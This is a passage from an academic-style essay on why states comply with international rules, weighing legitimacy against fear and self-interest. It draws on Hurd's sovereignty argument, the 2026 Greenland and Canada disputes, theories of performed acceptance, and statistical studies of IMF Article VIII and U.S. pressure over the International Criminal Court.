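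Suppose a dominant state wants 30 allied governments to keep a sensitive machine part from an enemy. Each government decides on 1,000 export licences a year, and the dominant state's inspectors can re-examine 300 of the 30,000 decisions, or 1%. If a forbidden sale is worth 10 units to the government that allows it, fear of punishment alone will stop the sale only if the penalty exceeds 10 ÷ 0.01 = 1,000 units, and a threat that large against an ally is hard to believe.

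Even a credible threat would secure compliance only where inspectors can check it. Inspectors can see whether an official completed the form, but they can seldom show that the official could have discovered, with a little digging, that the buyer was a front for the enemy. Officials who think the embargo is right have a reason to look into the buyer anyway.

The allies also face a collective action problem, because each would do best if the other 29 enforced the embargo while it kept selling. Hurd argues that internalization can remove this temptation, because a government that has adopted the common aim sees cooperation as sensible for itself too.

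Self-interest can also produce initiative. An ally that fears the same enemy will investigate who is behind front companies for its own safety, and a dominant state can pay for results when it can measure them. Dahl and Lindblom's argument is therefore most convincing where the ruler cannot measure results and the subordinate does not already want them. It is also a better explanation of why rulers seek legitimacy than evidence that they have it. Hurd reasons that if legitimacy is an efficient way to keep order within countries, something similar should develop among states to the extent that they form a society. But many useful institutions never develop, so he also needs evidence from how states behave.

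### Hurd's argument from borders

Hurd looked for that evidence in sovereignty, by which he means the rules requiring states to recognize each other and not to intervene in each other's territory. He chose it partly because it seems the least likely place to find international authority, since many scholars take sovereignty to mean that no authority exists above the state. But if states respect each other's borders because they believe they ought to, then a rule outside the state has authority over all of them.

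He looked for legitimacy by process of elimination. He asked what the world would look like if fear alone sustained borders, and what it would look like if self-interest alone did, then compared each answer with what states do.

If fear sustained borders, they would lie wherever opposing forces balanced, and some do. The frontier between Iran and Iraq shifted with the two countries' relative strength in the 1970s and 1980s, sometimes by treaty and sometimes by war. In 1992 Bosnia had internationally recognized borders but too few forces to hold them. Hurd quotes the Bosnian Serb general Ratko Mladić, who said "The army is a fact" and did not care whether other countries recognized the Serb state he was fighting for.

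Fear does not explain why some other borders hold. Western European countries barely defend borders they once fought over repeatedly. Some states could not stop a much stronger neighbour from invading, whatever they did. Hurd argues that if fear governed relations between states, stronger neighbours would often conquer them. Yet writing in 1999, he counted only one state, South Vietnam, that conquest had eliminated since 1945. Conquerors had much more often taken territories that other governments did not recognize as states, which suggests that recognition gave some protection.

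Deterrence may protect even an undefended border. Western Europe's borders lie inside an American-led alliance, so a country that attacked its neighbour there would face far more than the neighbour's army. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition drove it out within seven months. A state that decides against conquest because of what happened to Iraq is acting from fear, even if, as Hurd could argue, the coalition showed how deeply other states had internalized the rule.

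The low death rate of states is also more recent than the rule it is supposed to reflect. Hurd traces sovereignty to at least 1648, but Poland's neighbours divided up the last of its territory in 1795, and the Soviet Union annexed the three Baltic states in 1940. Conquest became rare only after 1945. The UN Charter had just outlawed it, which favours Hurd's explanation, but nuclear weapons and permanent American alliances date from the same years and could also explain the change.

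Hurd's older example is the Holy Roman Empire, where bishops and abbots governed small territories that could not have defended themselves. The political scientist Stephen Krasner observed that these territories became more vulnerable as the empire decayed, because they had drawn their legitimacy from it. Hurd replies that legitimacy must then have been protecting them. Almost all of the territories disappeared in 1803, but French armies had defeated the empire by then, so the territories lost the empire's protection at the same time as their legitimacy.

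### Whether respecting borders simply pays

Self-interest is a stronger rival. Hurd lists four reasons why a calculating state might leave its neighbours alone:

- Conquest may no longer be profitable, because an invader cannot easily carry off an economy based on services.
- Voters in a democracy may punish a government that attacks another democracy.
- War would disrupt trade on which both sides depend.
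- A reputation for following rules helps in later negotiations.

The political scientist Peter Liberman disputed the first reason, arguing that ruthless conquerors have extracted a great deal from modern economies, as Nazi Germany did from Western Europe. The other three are harder to dismiss, and together they could explain why most countries stay within their borders most of the time. The second reason depends partly on belief, since voters who punish a government for an invasion may do so because they think it was wrong.

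Hurd answers that if states respected their neighbours' sovereignty out of self-interest, we should see them keep recalculating whether to do so. He thinks this almost never happens. Foreign ministries argue over what counts as intervention, but they hardly ever ask whether to reject the rule of sovereignty itself. He calls this attitude "taken-for-grantedness" and adds that other governments are horrified by the few states that do ask.

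People also stop calculating when the answer is obvious. A shopkeeper does not routinely consider whether to rob the bank next door, and the reason could be honesty, fear of prison or knowing that the likely gain is not worth the risk. Chayes and Chayes made a related point about officials who save time by following established rules. A government may have decided long ago that invading its neighbour would be foolish and had no reason to reconsider.

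Foreign and defence ministries have not always treated the question as closed, either. In 1921 a Canadian officer drafted a plan to strike first into the northern United States if war threatened, and in 1930 the United States adopted War Plan Red, which provided for an invasion of Canada in a war with the British Empire. These plans show that public silence is weak evidence of what officials have considered, though they do not show that either country was weighing conquest, since militaries prepare for many wars that their governments do not expect.

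Elimination also works only if the list of explanations is complete. Fear might protect some borders and profit others, so the two together could explain most of the map even though neither explains all of it. Habit could account for much of the rest. Wong (2008) found a similar problem in *After Anarchy*, Hurd's later book on the UN Security Council. Hurd attributed small states' support for the new United Nations in 1945 to the legitimacy of the idea, but they may have just wanted some international body after a world war. Wong judged that Hurd's case studies offered "the assertion of evidence, rather than demonstration".

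Hurd's argument succeeds against the claim that borders merely reflect the balance of military power between neighbours. It is much less decisive against the claim that states respect borders out of self-interest. A state that believes in a rule and one that has settled on obeying it out of self-interest look the same until the benefits of obeying change or someone powerful starts to discuss those benefits openly.

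### The American claims on Greenland and Canada

Hurd used Canada's border with the United States as his example of an indefensible border. He wrote that even the most ambitious Canadian defence programme could not withstand an American invasion. President Donald Trump has since publicly questioned that border and the status of Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, a NATO ally of the United States.

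In January 2026 the White House said that Trump was discussing ways to acquire Greenland, including possible use of the US military. This alarmed European governments and set off intense diplomacy to calm the situation (Rasmussen and Jacobsen, *Greenland Parliament Ratifies Security Deal Agreed With Trump*, 2026). The United States, Denmark and Greenland announced an agreement on 18 September. Trump said it gave Washington "permanent control over security, and all other needs, in Greenland" (CBS News, *Denmark and Greenland leaders cautiously optimistic after security deal*, 2026). Denmark and Greenland replied the next day that no agreement would compromise the island's sovereignty (The Korea Times, *Greenland, Denmark say Trump deal won't compromise sovereignty*, 2026).

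The leaders signed the text at UN headquarters on 22 September. ABC News' *What to know about the agreement signed by President Trump* (2026) sets out its terms. The United States may expand its base in northwest Greenland, set up defence areas at two other sites and establish more later. Countries outside NATO may not build military installations on the island. The agreement has no end date and would still apply if Greenland became independent. It confirms Danish sovereignty over the island and accepts that Greenlanders may decide their own future.

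Greenland's parliament approved the agreement on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions. ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026) reported that Denmark's parliament approved it on 19 November by 109 to none. Only a diplomatic note to Washington then remained before the agreement could enter into force. Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, said the agreement respected Danish sovereignty. Greenland's foreign minister, Mute Egede, told lawmakers before their vote that peace and stability were "no longer something we can take for granted".

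All three explanations are consistent with the border staying unchanged. Someone who thinks legitimacy explains compliance can point out that the United States could have seized Greenland but instead negotiated and signed a text confirming Danish sovereignty. A rationalist can answer that the United States got the bases it wanted without having to conquer an ally.

The outcome is also consistent with coercion. Denmark and Greenland gave the United States wider military rights than it had before the threats began, and received a promise to respect what was already theirs. They may also have gained some protection, and the Greenlandic opposition party Naleraq complained about the lack of economic benefit rather than about force. Still, unanimous votes after months of threats are weak evidence that those voting thought the arrangement was rightful.

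Canada's case remains unsettled. Trump ruled out military force against it in January 2025 but said he would consider "economic force" to make it part of the United States, according to CBC News' *Carney tells NYT he studied risk of U.S.-led military action in Canada* (2026). After trade talks collapsed in August 2026, Trump imposed duties of 50 per cent on $28 billion of Canadian goods, and Canada retaliated in September. In an interview published that month, Prime Minister Mark Carney said he had studied the possibility of American military action. He did not expect it and called it an "extreme tail risk", but thought it would be irresponsible not to prepare. His government was also reviewing its purchase of American F-35 fighter jets and planning to rely less on the American satellite network Starlink.

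On 14 October Trump told a rally in Arizona that Canada would "end up being the 51st state" (Sutherland, 2026, *Trump Revives '51st State' Threat as Carney Issues Warning to Canada*). Carney spoke in Calgary the next day, ahead of a vote in Alberta on whether to hold a referendum on independence. Without naming the United States, he warned of people outside the country "working to break us, so they can own us".

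Both countries therefore take the border less for granted, in Hurd's sense, than they once did. An American president has treated annexation as an option, and a Canadian prime minister has prepared for an invasion that he thinks very unlikely. The rule against conquest may still limit the means of pursuing annexation, since Trump set military force aside in Canada's case but kept economic pressure. But invading Canada would also bring enormous losses, so a government that cared nothing for the rule could make the same choice.

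Hurd has a partial defence. He wrote that most challenges to sovereignty try to redraw particular borders without changing the system of sovereign states, and a proposal to make Canada the fifty-first state is such a challenge. European alarm over Greenland also fits his prediction about how other governments treat a state that questions the rule. But this defence makes the Canadian example much less persuasive. If a government can accept sovereignty in general and still want its neighbour's land, general acceptance does not explain why any particular weak country is safe.

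The claims also show that a state's compliance depends heavily on who within it has internalized the rule. Written law and official routine can preserve the rule through many changes of government, but they did not stop one president from reopening the question of borders with both Canada and Denmark. Both countries now have to plan for what the next American leader might want, which is the kind of calculation Hurd thought most states no longer made about their borders.

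## The view that acceptance is often only performed

Hurd observed that foreign ministries hardly ever ask whether to reject the rule of sovereignty, and he took this as a sign that they believe in it. Other scholars would conclude nothing from official silence, or even from official praise. Weak states have good reason to show strong ones respect whatever they privately think, so public deference is little evidence of belief.

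### What the weak say in public and in private

The political scientist James Scott made this argument in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). He called what subordinates say in front of the powerful the "public transcript" and what they say among themselves the "hidden transcript". One of his examples is Aggie, an enslaved cook in the American South. She kept silent while her master beat her daughter, but after he left she told a governess she trusted that a day of vengeance was coming. Anyone who saw her only in the master's presence would have thought her loyal.

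Scott warned that historians who rely on official records will overestimate consent, because those records mostly preserve the public transcript. For states, the public transcript includes a delegation's speeches in the conference hall, while its private views are found in the cables it sends home. But Scott mainly studied slavery, serfdom and caste, where masters could punish people almost at will, and few governments today are that vulnerable to punishment.

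In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Kuran (1989) used the term "preference falsification" for publicly stating a preference that differs from the one a person would express in a secret ballot. People do it to gain rewards and avoid punishment, although they dislike compromising their integrity. Kuran thought this could mislead everyone, including a regime's enemies. In September 1977 a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, and 16 months later he fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, had told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

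### Havel's greengrocer

The Czech dissident Havel (1978), in *The Power of the Powerless*, described a greengrocer under communist rule who puts the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. Headquarters sent him the poster along with the onions and carrots. He displays it because everyone does and because refusing could bring trouble. Its real message to his superiors is that he is obedient and wants to be left in peace. Havel adds that the greengrocer would be ashamed to display a sign saying he obeys out of fear, and that the official slogan lets him hide this fear from himself as well as from others.

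Nobody reads the slogan, but thousands of such signs together remind people what the authorities expect. An office worker who hangs a similar slogan in a corridor never notices the greengrocer's, yet by displaying them, each makes it harder for the other to refuse. Havel wrote that citizens need not believe the official claims, but "they must behave as though they did". If the greengrocer stops displaying his sign, he loses his post as manager and part of his pay, and his children may lose their chance of higher education. Most of those who punish him do not believe in the slogan either, but act because others expect it of them.

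A system can therefore outlast belief in it. Havel thought that regimes in the Soviet bloc survived partly because people performed acceptance and partly because the bloc's armies could intervene when a member's regime was in trouble.

### Carney's speech at Davos

In *Davos 2026*, his speech to the World Economic Forum on 20 January, Carney (2026) applied Havel's story to the American-led order. He said that countries like Canada had joined the institutions of the "rules-based international order" and praised its principles while knowing that the story told about that order was "partially false". The strongest states, he argued, exempted themselves when it suited them and enforced trade rules unevenly, and international law applied more or less strictly depending on who was accused and who was the victim. He said Canada and others had mostly avoided pointing this out.

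Carney called the fiction useful. American dominance had helped provide open sea lanes, a stable financial system, collective security and support for settling disputes, and under its protection Canada could prosper and pursue a foreign policy based on its values. He said the bargain had broken down because great powers had begun using tariffs, financial infrastructure and supply chains as weapons. He warned that compliance would not keep governments safe, though many still hoped it would.

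He urged countries and companies to take down their signs. For countries, this meant no longer describing the order as if it worked as advertised, and holding allies and rivals to the same standards. He also urged them to build institutions that do what they claim to do, and to become less vulnerable to retaliation.

Carney's speech supports the idea of performed acceptance only in part. A government can believe that a rule is right while knowing that powerful states break it, and complaining about double standards makes little sense unless one accepts the standard. Carney reaffirmed Canada's commitment to territorial integrity and to the UN Charter's limits on the use of force. He admitted that Canada had pretended the rules bound everyone, not that it had pretended to believe in them. A leader who wants his country to depend less on the United States also has reason to say publicly that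 it was never really fooled.

### Whether the comparison is fair

McBrien and Wittes (2026) point out in *The Situation* that the analogy casts the United States as the Communist Party. They defend the speech but find the choice of Havel depressing, because he had admired what America used to represent.

Several critics reject the comparison altogether. In Internationale Politik's *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (2026), Thorsten Benner argues that the United States never forced its allies to profess belief in anything. They received security and open markets, and could oppose major American decisions without fear. The German chancellor Gerhard Schröder won the 2002 election by opposing war in Iraq. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The flaws in Mark Carney's new world order*, the economist George Magnus adds that countries joined the order because many of them believed in what it represented.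 *Davos Never Learns*, from the Czech-based Sinopsis, calls it "simply bizarre" to equate the repression in Czechoslovakia after 1968 with the postwar liberal order. It also accuses Carney of hypocrisy for announcing a strategic partnership with China's communist government a week earlier.

These critics are right about coercion, since no ally risked anything like the greengrocer's punishment. But Carney described countries that kept up a pretence because it brought them benefits, much as a supplier might flatter a good customer. Their praise would still be poor evidence of belief, because they had an interest in giving it.

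Sandy Hollway, a former Australian diplomat, denies that there was any pretence. He wrote for the Lowy Institute that "we have genuinely believed in a rules-based order" and should leave the signs up. He and Carney both use "we" for the order's supporters, but they cannot both be right about all of them, and their public statements cannot prove what officials privately thought.

Many other governments had not been pretending to believe in the order. Developing countries have long criticized its double standards openly, according to an article in the Taipei Times (2026). The article quotes the Saudi foreign minister, who said with relief a few weeks after Carney's speech that "finally, we are, all of us, being honest with each other". Decades of such criticism did not bring the order down, which suggests that it depended more on American power, or on the support of a few important allies,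 than on everyone's willingness to pretend.

The Lowy Institute's *Middle powers can't run the world* likewise doubts that wishful thinking caused the crisis and points to changes in material power. Benner also observes that President Trump had already dropped the pretence by saying he did not need international law. Havel's greengrocer threatened the regime by taking down his sign because the regime still depended on its slogans. An ally that stops pretending has less effect on a dominant state that no longer cares about the pretence.

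### How acceptance can collapse suddenly

If states are only performing acceptance, it can disappear much faster than beliefs normally change. The sociologist Granovetter (1978) explained how in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will. His example was a crowd of 100 people on the edge of a riot, but the same reasoning applies to ten states that privately resent a dominant state's conduct.

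Suppose there are ten states. The first will speak out even if no other has, the second once one other has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, which waits for nine. When the first state speaks, the second follows, then the third, until all ten have spoken.

If the second state's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first state still speaks out, but nobody follows because every other state needs at least two others to speak first. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, yet the number of states speaking out falls from ten to one. An observer would probably describe the original group as united in revolt and the changed one as loyal except for one dissenter.

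Kuran's model suggests where thresholds come from. Let x be the strength of a state's private wish for a different order, from 0 to 1, where a state above 0.5 would vote for change in a secret ballot. Let S be the share of the ten states that have already spoken out. Kuran assumed that taking a side is more rewarding the more support it has, and that people pay a price for misrepresenting their views. He left the exact amounts open. Suppose that the reward is half the share of states on the chosen side, and that a state's satisfaction from honesty is 1 minus the distance between its public position and its private one. Then

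value of speaking out = 0.5S + x

value of staying loyal = 0.5(1 − S) + (1 − x).

Speaking out is at least as good when 0.5S + x ≥ 1.5 − 0.5S − x, which simplifies to

x ≥ 0.75 − 0.5S.

A state will therefore speak first only if its discontent, x, is at least 0.75. Once one of the ten states has spoken, the second needs only 0.70. The third needs 0.65, and the tenth needs 0.30. If the ten states have exactly these values, all of them speak. But if the second state's discontent is 0.65 instead of 0.70, it waits for two others to speak, and only the first state does, even though five of the ten would vote for change in a secret ballot.

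When the chain runs to the end, the last four states to join have values between 0.45 and 0.30. They would have voted to keep the old order and spoke out against it only because most other states had. Public rejection can therefore be as insincere as public support. Kuran notes that many of the Shah's supporters switched to Khomeini as the Shah's defeat became more likely, while some stayed loyal at great personal risk.

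Real governments do not follow such precise rules. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, added small random errors to each person's decision and studied groups with a fairly strong interest in acting. In groups of 100 or 1,000, somebody usually acted early by accident and kept the movement going where it would otherwise have stalled, so the outcome became predictable. In groups of ten, the outcome remained almost as unpredictable as before. The result for small groups is more relevant to a dominant state with only a few important allies.

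Kuran also gave people different weights, since an army lieutenant in the capital matters more to a regime than a peasant in a remote region. This could explain why a speech by a close ally like Canada drew more attention than decades of criticism from developing countries. His model fits states less well when it assumes that each person is too unimportant to change the political order and so ignores how their choice might affect it, whereas a major ally has to consider whether its defection would damage an order it benefits from.

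### Sincere consent that power has produced

The Italian communist Antonio Gramsci also traced consent to power, but he did not think people were only pretending. In the notebooks he wrote in prison between 1929 and 1935, he argued that a ruling class leads as well as dominates. Its view of the world becomes common sense through schools, churches, newspapers and associations, and other classes come to regard arrangements that favour the rulers as natural or as good for everyone. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Cox extended this argument to world politics, where international institutions can present a dominant state's preferred rules as universal principles.

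The legal scholar Joyce argues in *Keeping the (Neoliberal) Sign in the Window* that Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan combined new policies with a long campaign that changed what the public regarded as common sense. Joyce thinks Carney still accepts much of the result, because Carney treats free-market policy as a truth to live by rather than as another sign displayed without belief.

On Scott's account, a finance minister who praises free trade in public might admit in confidence to having flattered the Americans, whereas on Gramsci's the minister would repeat the praise and mean it. Scott argued against the stronger versions of Gramsci's view because he thought subordinates seldom accept the ideas that justify their position. Havel's essay contains some of both views, since the greengrocer's slogan also helps him deceive himself, and people can grow comfortable with a ritual they first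 performed out of fear.

Hurd argues that a belief produced by coercion still works differently from coercion, because a government that holds it obeys even when nobody is watching or threatening it. He is replying to those who think that consent produced by power is only coercion in disguise. The origin of the belief matters much less for predicting behaviour than for moral legitimacy, where it matters a great deal because few people think that a ruler gains the right to rule by indoctrinating its subjects. But Hurd's reply assumes that the belief exists, so it does not answer Scott, who doubts that it does.

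### What a public act of consent does

The political theorist David Beetham gave a better answer to Scott in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991). He thought Weber was wrong to reduce legitimacy to people's beliefs. In Beetham's account, power is legitimate to the extent that it follows established rules, that beliefs shared by rulers and subordinates can justify those rules, and that subordinates show consent through their actions. Swearing an oath, voting in an election or signing an agreement helps to legitimate power even when the person acts out of self-interest. The act creates a commitment that the ruler can cite when third parties question the ruler's position.

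A government that signs a treaty to get a loan still gives its partners grounds to complain if it breaks the treaty. In discussing Carney's speech, Joyce makes the related point that all institutions, including sovereign states, depend on people acting as if certain premises were true, so taking part in a shared fiction is not necessarily dishonest.

If legitimacy is defined as belief, Beetham's acts of consent may help cause legitimacy, but they don't constitute it. They can persuade onlookers that others accept a rule, and they may gradually lead the person performing them to accept it too. Both effects are weaker when everyone knows that the person had no choice. The greengrocer's neighbours can tell from his sign that the authorities are strong, but not whether he thinks they have a right to rule.

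### How to tell sincere acceptance from performance

The most direct evidence would be what officials say when the dominant state cannot hear them. If they defend a rule as warmly in cables, minutes and diaries as in public speeches, their acceptance is probably sincere. But private statements also have an audience, and a diplomat writing to a minister known to admire the United States may be falsifying preferences too.

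Secret ballots come closest to revealing what Kuran calls private preferences. The UN General Assembly uses them to elect the Security Council's non-permanent members, and candidates have often complained of receiving fewer votes than other governments had promised. These shortfalls show that states misrepresent their preferences when nobody can check. But governments are choosing between countries in these elections, and they hardly ever vote in secret on whether a rule or a dominant state deserves obedience.

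The timing of private doubts is a more reliable guide than the speed of a collapse. A sudden wave of defections suggests that many states had been hiding their views, but as the ten-state example shows, some that join late may start hiding their views only then. If a government's internal papers criticize the order for years before it says anything in public, its earlier praise was probably a performance. If the criticism begins only after other governments have spoken out, it more likely changed its mind or followed the others. Canadian cabinet papers from the 1990s could therefore provide better evidence than the Davos speech. They would support Carney's account if they showed ministers describing the order to each other as a useful fiction, and Hollway's if they showed ministers defending it to each other as right.

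## How researchers try to tell belief apart from fear and interest

Governments usually keep cabinet papers closed for decades, so researchers mostly have to infer why a state obeyed a rule from its conduct and public statements. Fear, self-interest and belief can all lead to the same conduct, and officials may not know their own motives. Hurd considered five ways around this problem in his 1999 article and found a flaw in each. Other researchers have used statistics, experiments and interviews to look for evidence that favours one motive over the others.

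### Hurd's five methods

The simplest method is to count how often states follow a rule. Hurd allows that a very high rate may be a first sign of legitimacy, but nobody has a standard for how high the rate must be. He asks what anyone could conclude from a compliance rate of 20, 70 or 98 per cent. A high rate can also simply mean that the rule was easy to follow.

A researcher can also ask officials why they complied, or read what they said at the time. This evidence is closer to their motives, but officials have reasons to overstate either their belief in the authority or their self-interest. A foreign minister may want to look like a good international citizen at the United Nations and a tough bargainer at home.

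The excuses governments give for breaking rules can reveal more than their reasons for complying. A government that breaks a rule and then claims to have followed it evidently expects somebody to care. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, President Vladimir Putin invoked the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. This suggests that he thought some audience took the Charter seriously, but it is hardly evidence that he took it seriously himself. Hurd observes that governments almost always justify their wars by international norms, so researchers still have to work out whether a government believes in the norms it cites.

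Hurd takes another method from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who defined legitimacy by whether other centres of power come to the aid of an institution under threat. For example, an army might declare its loyalty to the constitution during a crisis, but its generals may be protecting their own positions. Similarly, the European governments that backed Denmark over Greenland also had an alliance and their own borders to protect.

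The last method is to rule out fear and interest and infer that states comply out of belief, as Hurd did with sovereignty. This fails if the researcher has overlooked another explanation. In one variant, researchers look for orders that collapsed after losing their legitimacy, but an order such as the Holy Roman Empire may have lost its military protection at the same time.

Hurd concedes that none of the five methods could strictly prove a claim wrong. He still argues that researchers should not assume coercion or self-interest by default, because those explanations are just as hard to prove. He also thinks Chayes and Chayes went too far in calling such claims impossible to test, since a difference in motive that matters should have some observable effect.

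### A promise about foreign currency

The longest-running statistical dispute is about Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty. Countries that accept it promise to let people obtain foreign currency to pay for imports, interest and other ordinary transactions. A government running out of dollars will be tempted to break this promise by rationing them.

IMF members may put off accepting Article VIII for as long as they like, but they cannot withdraw once they have accepted it. The Fund gives no direct reward for accepting and has seldom punished a breach. This makes the article a useful test, because fear of punishment by the Fund is unlikely to explain much of what governments do.

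Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, compared up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. After allowing for economic conditions, she estimated that accepting Article VIII lowered a country's chance of restricting payments in a given year by 18 percentage points, from 87% to 69%. The effect was largest, at about 27 points, two years after a country had last imposed restrictions. It had almost vanished after six years, when few countries went back to restrictions whether or not they had accepted the article.

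Simmons did not attribute this effect to belief in the rule. She argued that governments keep the promise to protect their reputation with investors and traders, who can take their business elsewhere. Several of her results for the countries that had accepted Article VIII fit this explanation:

- Countries borrowing from the IMF were more likely to break the rule, so the Fund was apparently not using its loans to enforce it.
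- Poorer countries broke the rule less often when world interest rates were high and competition for capital was stronger, even though high rates made their payments harder to meet.
- A country was much more likely to break the rule if others in its region were doing so, which would make its own breach less damaging to its reputation.

The interest-rate result is the best evidence that governments were weighing the consequences of a breach. A state that has internalized a rule should not respond much to moderate changes in those consequences, but these governments did. They also broke the rule more often when their balance of payments was weak, but that finding is more ambiguous because a country that has run out of foreign currency may be unable to comply whatever it believes. The regional pattern could also come from the conformity that Goodman and Jinks call acculturation.

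Simmons's finding about the rule of law is the one most likely to reflect belief. She used a six-point scale, from a firm that rates political risk for investors, that gives high scores to countries with strong courts and orderly politics. Moving from 2.3 to 5.7 lowered the predicted chance of a breach by 45 percentage points. Democracy made no difference once she controlled for the rule of law. Officials who respect courts at home may carry the same attitude into foreign affairs. But a country with a good legal reputation also has more to lose with investors, and a rating made for investors can't be used to separate the two explanations.

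### Whether the promise or the country made the difference

Simmons's comparison may have a selection effect, since governments choose whether to accept Article VIII. She acknowledged this but did not correct for it, partly because she saw no good statistical instrument. She thought it unlikely to explain her results, because a promise that a country cannot withdraw will eventually become inconvenient in ways its government did not foresee.

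von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, argued that selection explained much of the result. In Simmons's data, countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations, or 26 per cent. The others did so in 1,326 of 1,746, or 76 per cent.

A gap like this can appear even if a treaty does nothing. Suppose that 50 governments favour free markets and restrict payments in 20 per cent of years, while 50 others do not and restrict payments in 80 per cent of years. Signing changes neither group's conduct. If 40 of the first group sign and only 10 of the second, the two averages are

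signatories: (40 × 20% + 10 × 80%) / 50 = 32%

non-signatories: (10 × 20% + 40 × 80%) / 50 = 68%.

The treaty appears to lower restrictions by 36 percentage points, and all of that comes from who signed.

A researcher who could measure support for free markets could compare like with like. Von Stein's concern was with causes that nobody can measure, such as a leader's determination to pursue the policies that the IMF favours. She modelled the decision to sign and the decision to restrict payments together:

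tendency to sign = measured conditions + u

tendency to restrict = measured conditions + e

Here u and e stand for everything missing from the data. The ordinary comparison is sound if they are unrelated. But if governments that are unusually keen to sign are also unusually reluctant to restrict, u and e are negatively correlated, and the comparison attributes to the treaty an effect of the governments' own preferences. Von Stein estimated a correlation of −0.53 among countries that had signed and −0.34 among the others, though the second estimate could have arisen by chance.

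With this correction, signing Article VIII lowered the chance that a country would restrict payments again by 13 percentage points in the first year after it lifted restrictions, and had almost no effect after that. Von Stein concluded that between 31 and 95 per cent of the effect in the ordinary comparison came from selection. She also found that the share of future signatories restricting payments fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before they signed. The IMF usually urged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions. In her view, the article worked mainly as a screen, showing investors which governments already meant to keep their markets open.

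Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain governments, because a sensible government signs only if it expects to comply, and signing gives it more to lose from a breach. They added that a government may remove restrictions early because it intends to sign, in which case the improvement before signing is partly an effect of the treaty. Von Stein had anticipated this argument. She pointed out that countries restricted payments more in later years than in the year they signed, which would be surprising if they were trying to build a good reputation.

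Simmons and Hopkins also reran von Stein's model with and without the correction for selection, leaving her other choices in place. One year after a country's last restriction, the estimated effect of Article VIII was 16.4 points without the correction and 12.9 with it. After two years, the effect had nearly disappeared even without the correction, falling to 2.3 points, compared with 1.2 with it. They traced most of the difference from Simmons's results to how each model handled the time since a country's last restriction.

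They found a more serious fault in the equation for signing. Von Stein had included a variable marking the years after a country has signed, which identifies signatories perfectly. A standard model of this kind has no valid solution when one variable identifies signatories perfectly, although some software reports a solution anyway.

Simmons and Hopkins made their own estimate using matching, which compares signatories only with non-signatories in similar measured conditions. They found a substantial effect, close to Simmons's original one. Their criticism of von Stein's calculation is convincing, but matching doesn't remove her underlying concern, because two countries can have the same growth, reserves and trade but differ in whether their finance minister is committed to open markets.

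### Governments that inherit a promise

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by studying changes of government, because the new leaders did not choose the commitment. In *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009) studied what happened when a country had accepted Article VIII and its executive later moved from right to left. Left-wing governments are usually more willing to control flows of money, so they may not share the preferences that led the country to sign.

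Grieco and colleagues also used matching and found that a government's shift to the left weakened the effect of Article VIII without removing it. This is better evidence that the commitment itself matters than a comparison in which the government that signed is still in office. It is not conclusive, since party labels are a rough guide to policy and central bankers may stay when ministers leave.

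The finding is also evidence about who within a state holds a belief. If acceptance of Article VIII had spread through a country's institutions, a new government should have made little difference to the country's conduct. The weaker effect suggests that compliance depended partly on who was in office. The effect that remained under left-wing governments could reflect belief or habit among officials, but these governments also need foreign lenders and may have kept the promise to reassure them.

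### American pressure on members of the International Criminal Court

Breaking Article VIII can save a government money in a crisis, but nobody was pressing governments to break it. The United States did press governments over the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. After the court's founding treaty took effect in 2002, the United States asked them to sign agreements not to surrender Americans to the court. It feared that prosecutors would bring politically motivated charges against American soldiers and officials over alleged crimes on a member's territory.

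Cotton and Odongo (2007) describe the penalties for refusing to sign. A law passed in August 2002 ended military aid to members of the court that had not signed, starting in July 2003. It exempted NATO members and certain other allies, and allowed the president to excuse more countries. Congress later extended the threat to an economic assistance fund with a budget of over $2.5 billion. By May 2007, about 100 governments had reportedly signed, while 54 had publicly refused.

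In *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, Kelley (2007) examined why some members of the International Criminal Court signed agreements with the United States not to surrender Americans to the court, while others refused. She found that American power and the threat to military aid led some states to sign. But many of those that refused emphasized the court's moral value, and states with a strong rule of law at home emphasized the importance of keeping their commitment to it. She concluded that states' preferences are partly moral, and that treaties constrain their members as well as screening out states that are unlikely to comply.

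The campaign is a better test of fear than Article VIII because the strongest state in the world was threatening states that kept the rule. If fear of that state had been the only motive, governments exposed to its penalties should have signed. But the exemptions make the 54 refusals weaker evidence, because a NATO member could refuse without risking its military aid.

Africa provides harder cases. Cotton and Odongo list 47 countries south of the Sahara, 29 of them members of the court. Of those members, 22 signed and seven (Kenya, Lesotho, Mali, Namibia, Niger, South Africa and Tanzania) refused. Kenya lost $13 million for training and equipping its troops, and Mali lost $309,000 a year. Most African members therefore gave in, or at least found signing acceptable, but a few poor countries refused at a real cost.

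All seven of these countries belonged to the court. Membership may have committed them to it, or countries that already cared about the court may have been more likely to join. A state outside the court also had much less reason to refuse, since it had no duty to surrender anyone.

Cotton and Odongo consider four reasons why the seven held out:

- their ties to regional organizations
- pressure from civil society
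- a belief that signing would violate their treaty obligations
- a belief that the American request violated their sovereignty

Only the third reason involves obeying the court's treaty because it is binding. A government that refused because it resented American pressure was rejecting the authority of the United States, and it could do that without accepting the court's. The European Union supported the court and opposed the American agreements, so an African government that depended on European aid and trade could also have had a material reason to refuse. Some governments may have expected the United States to relent. American commanders complained that the cuts were hurting cooperation against terrorism, and in 2006 Congress restored one of the main training programmes.

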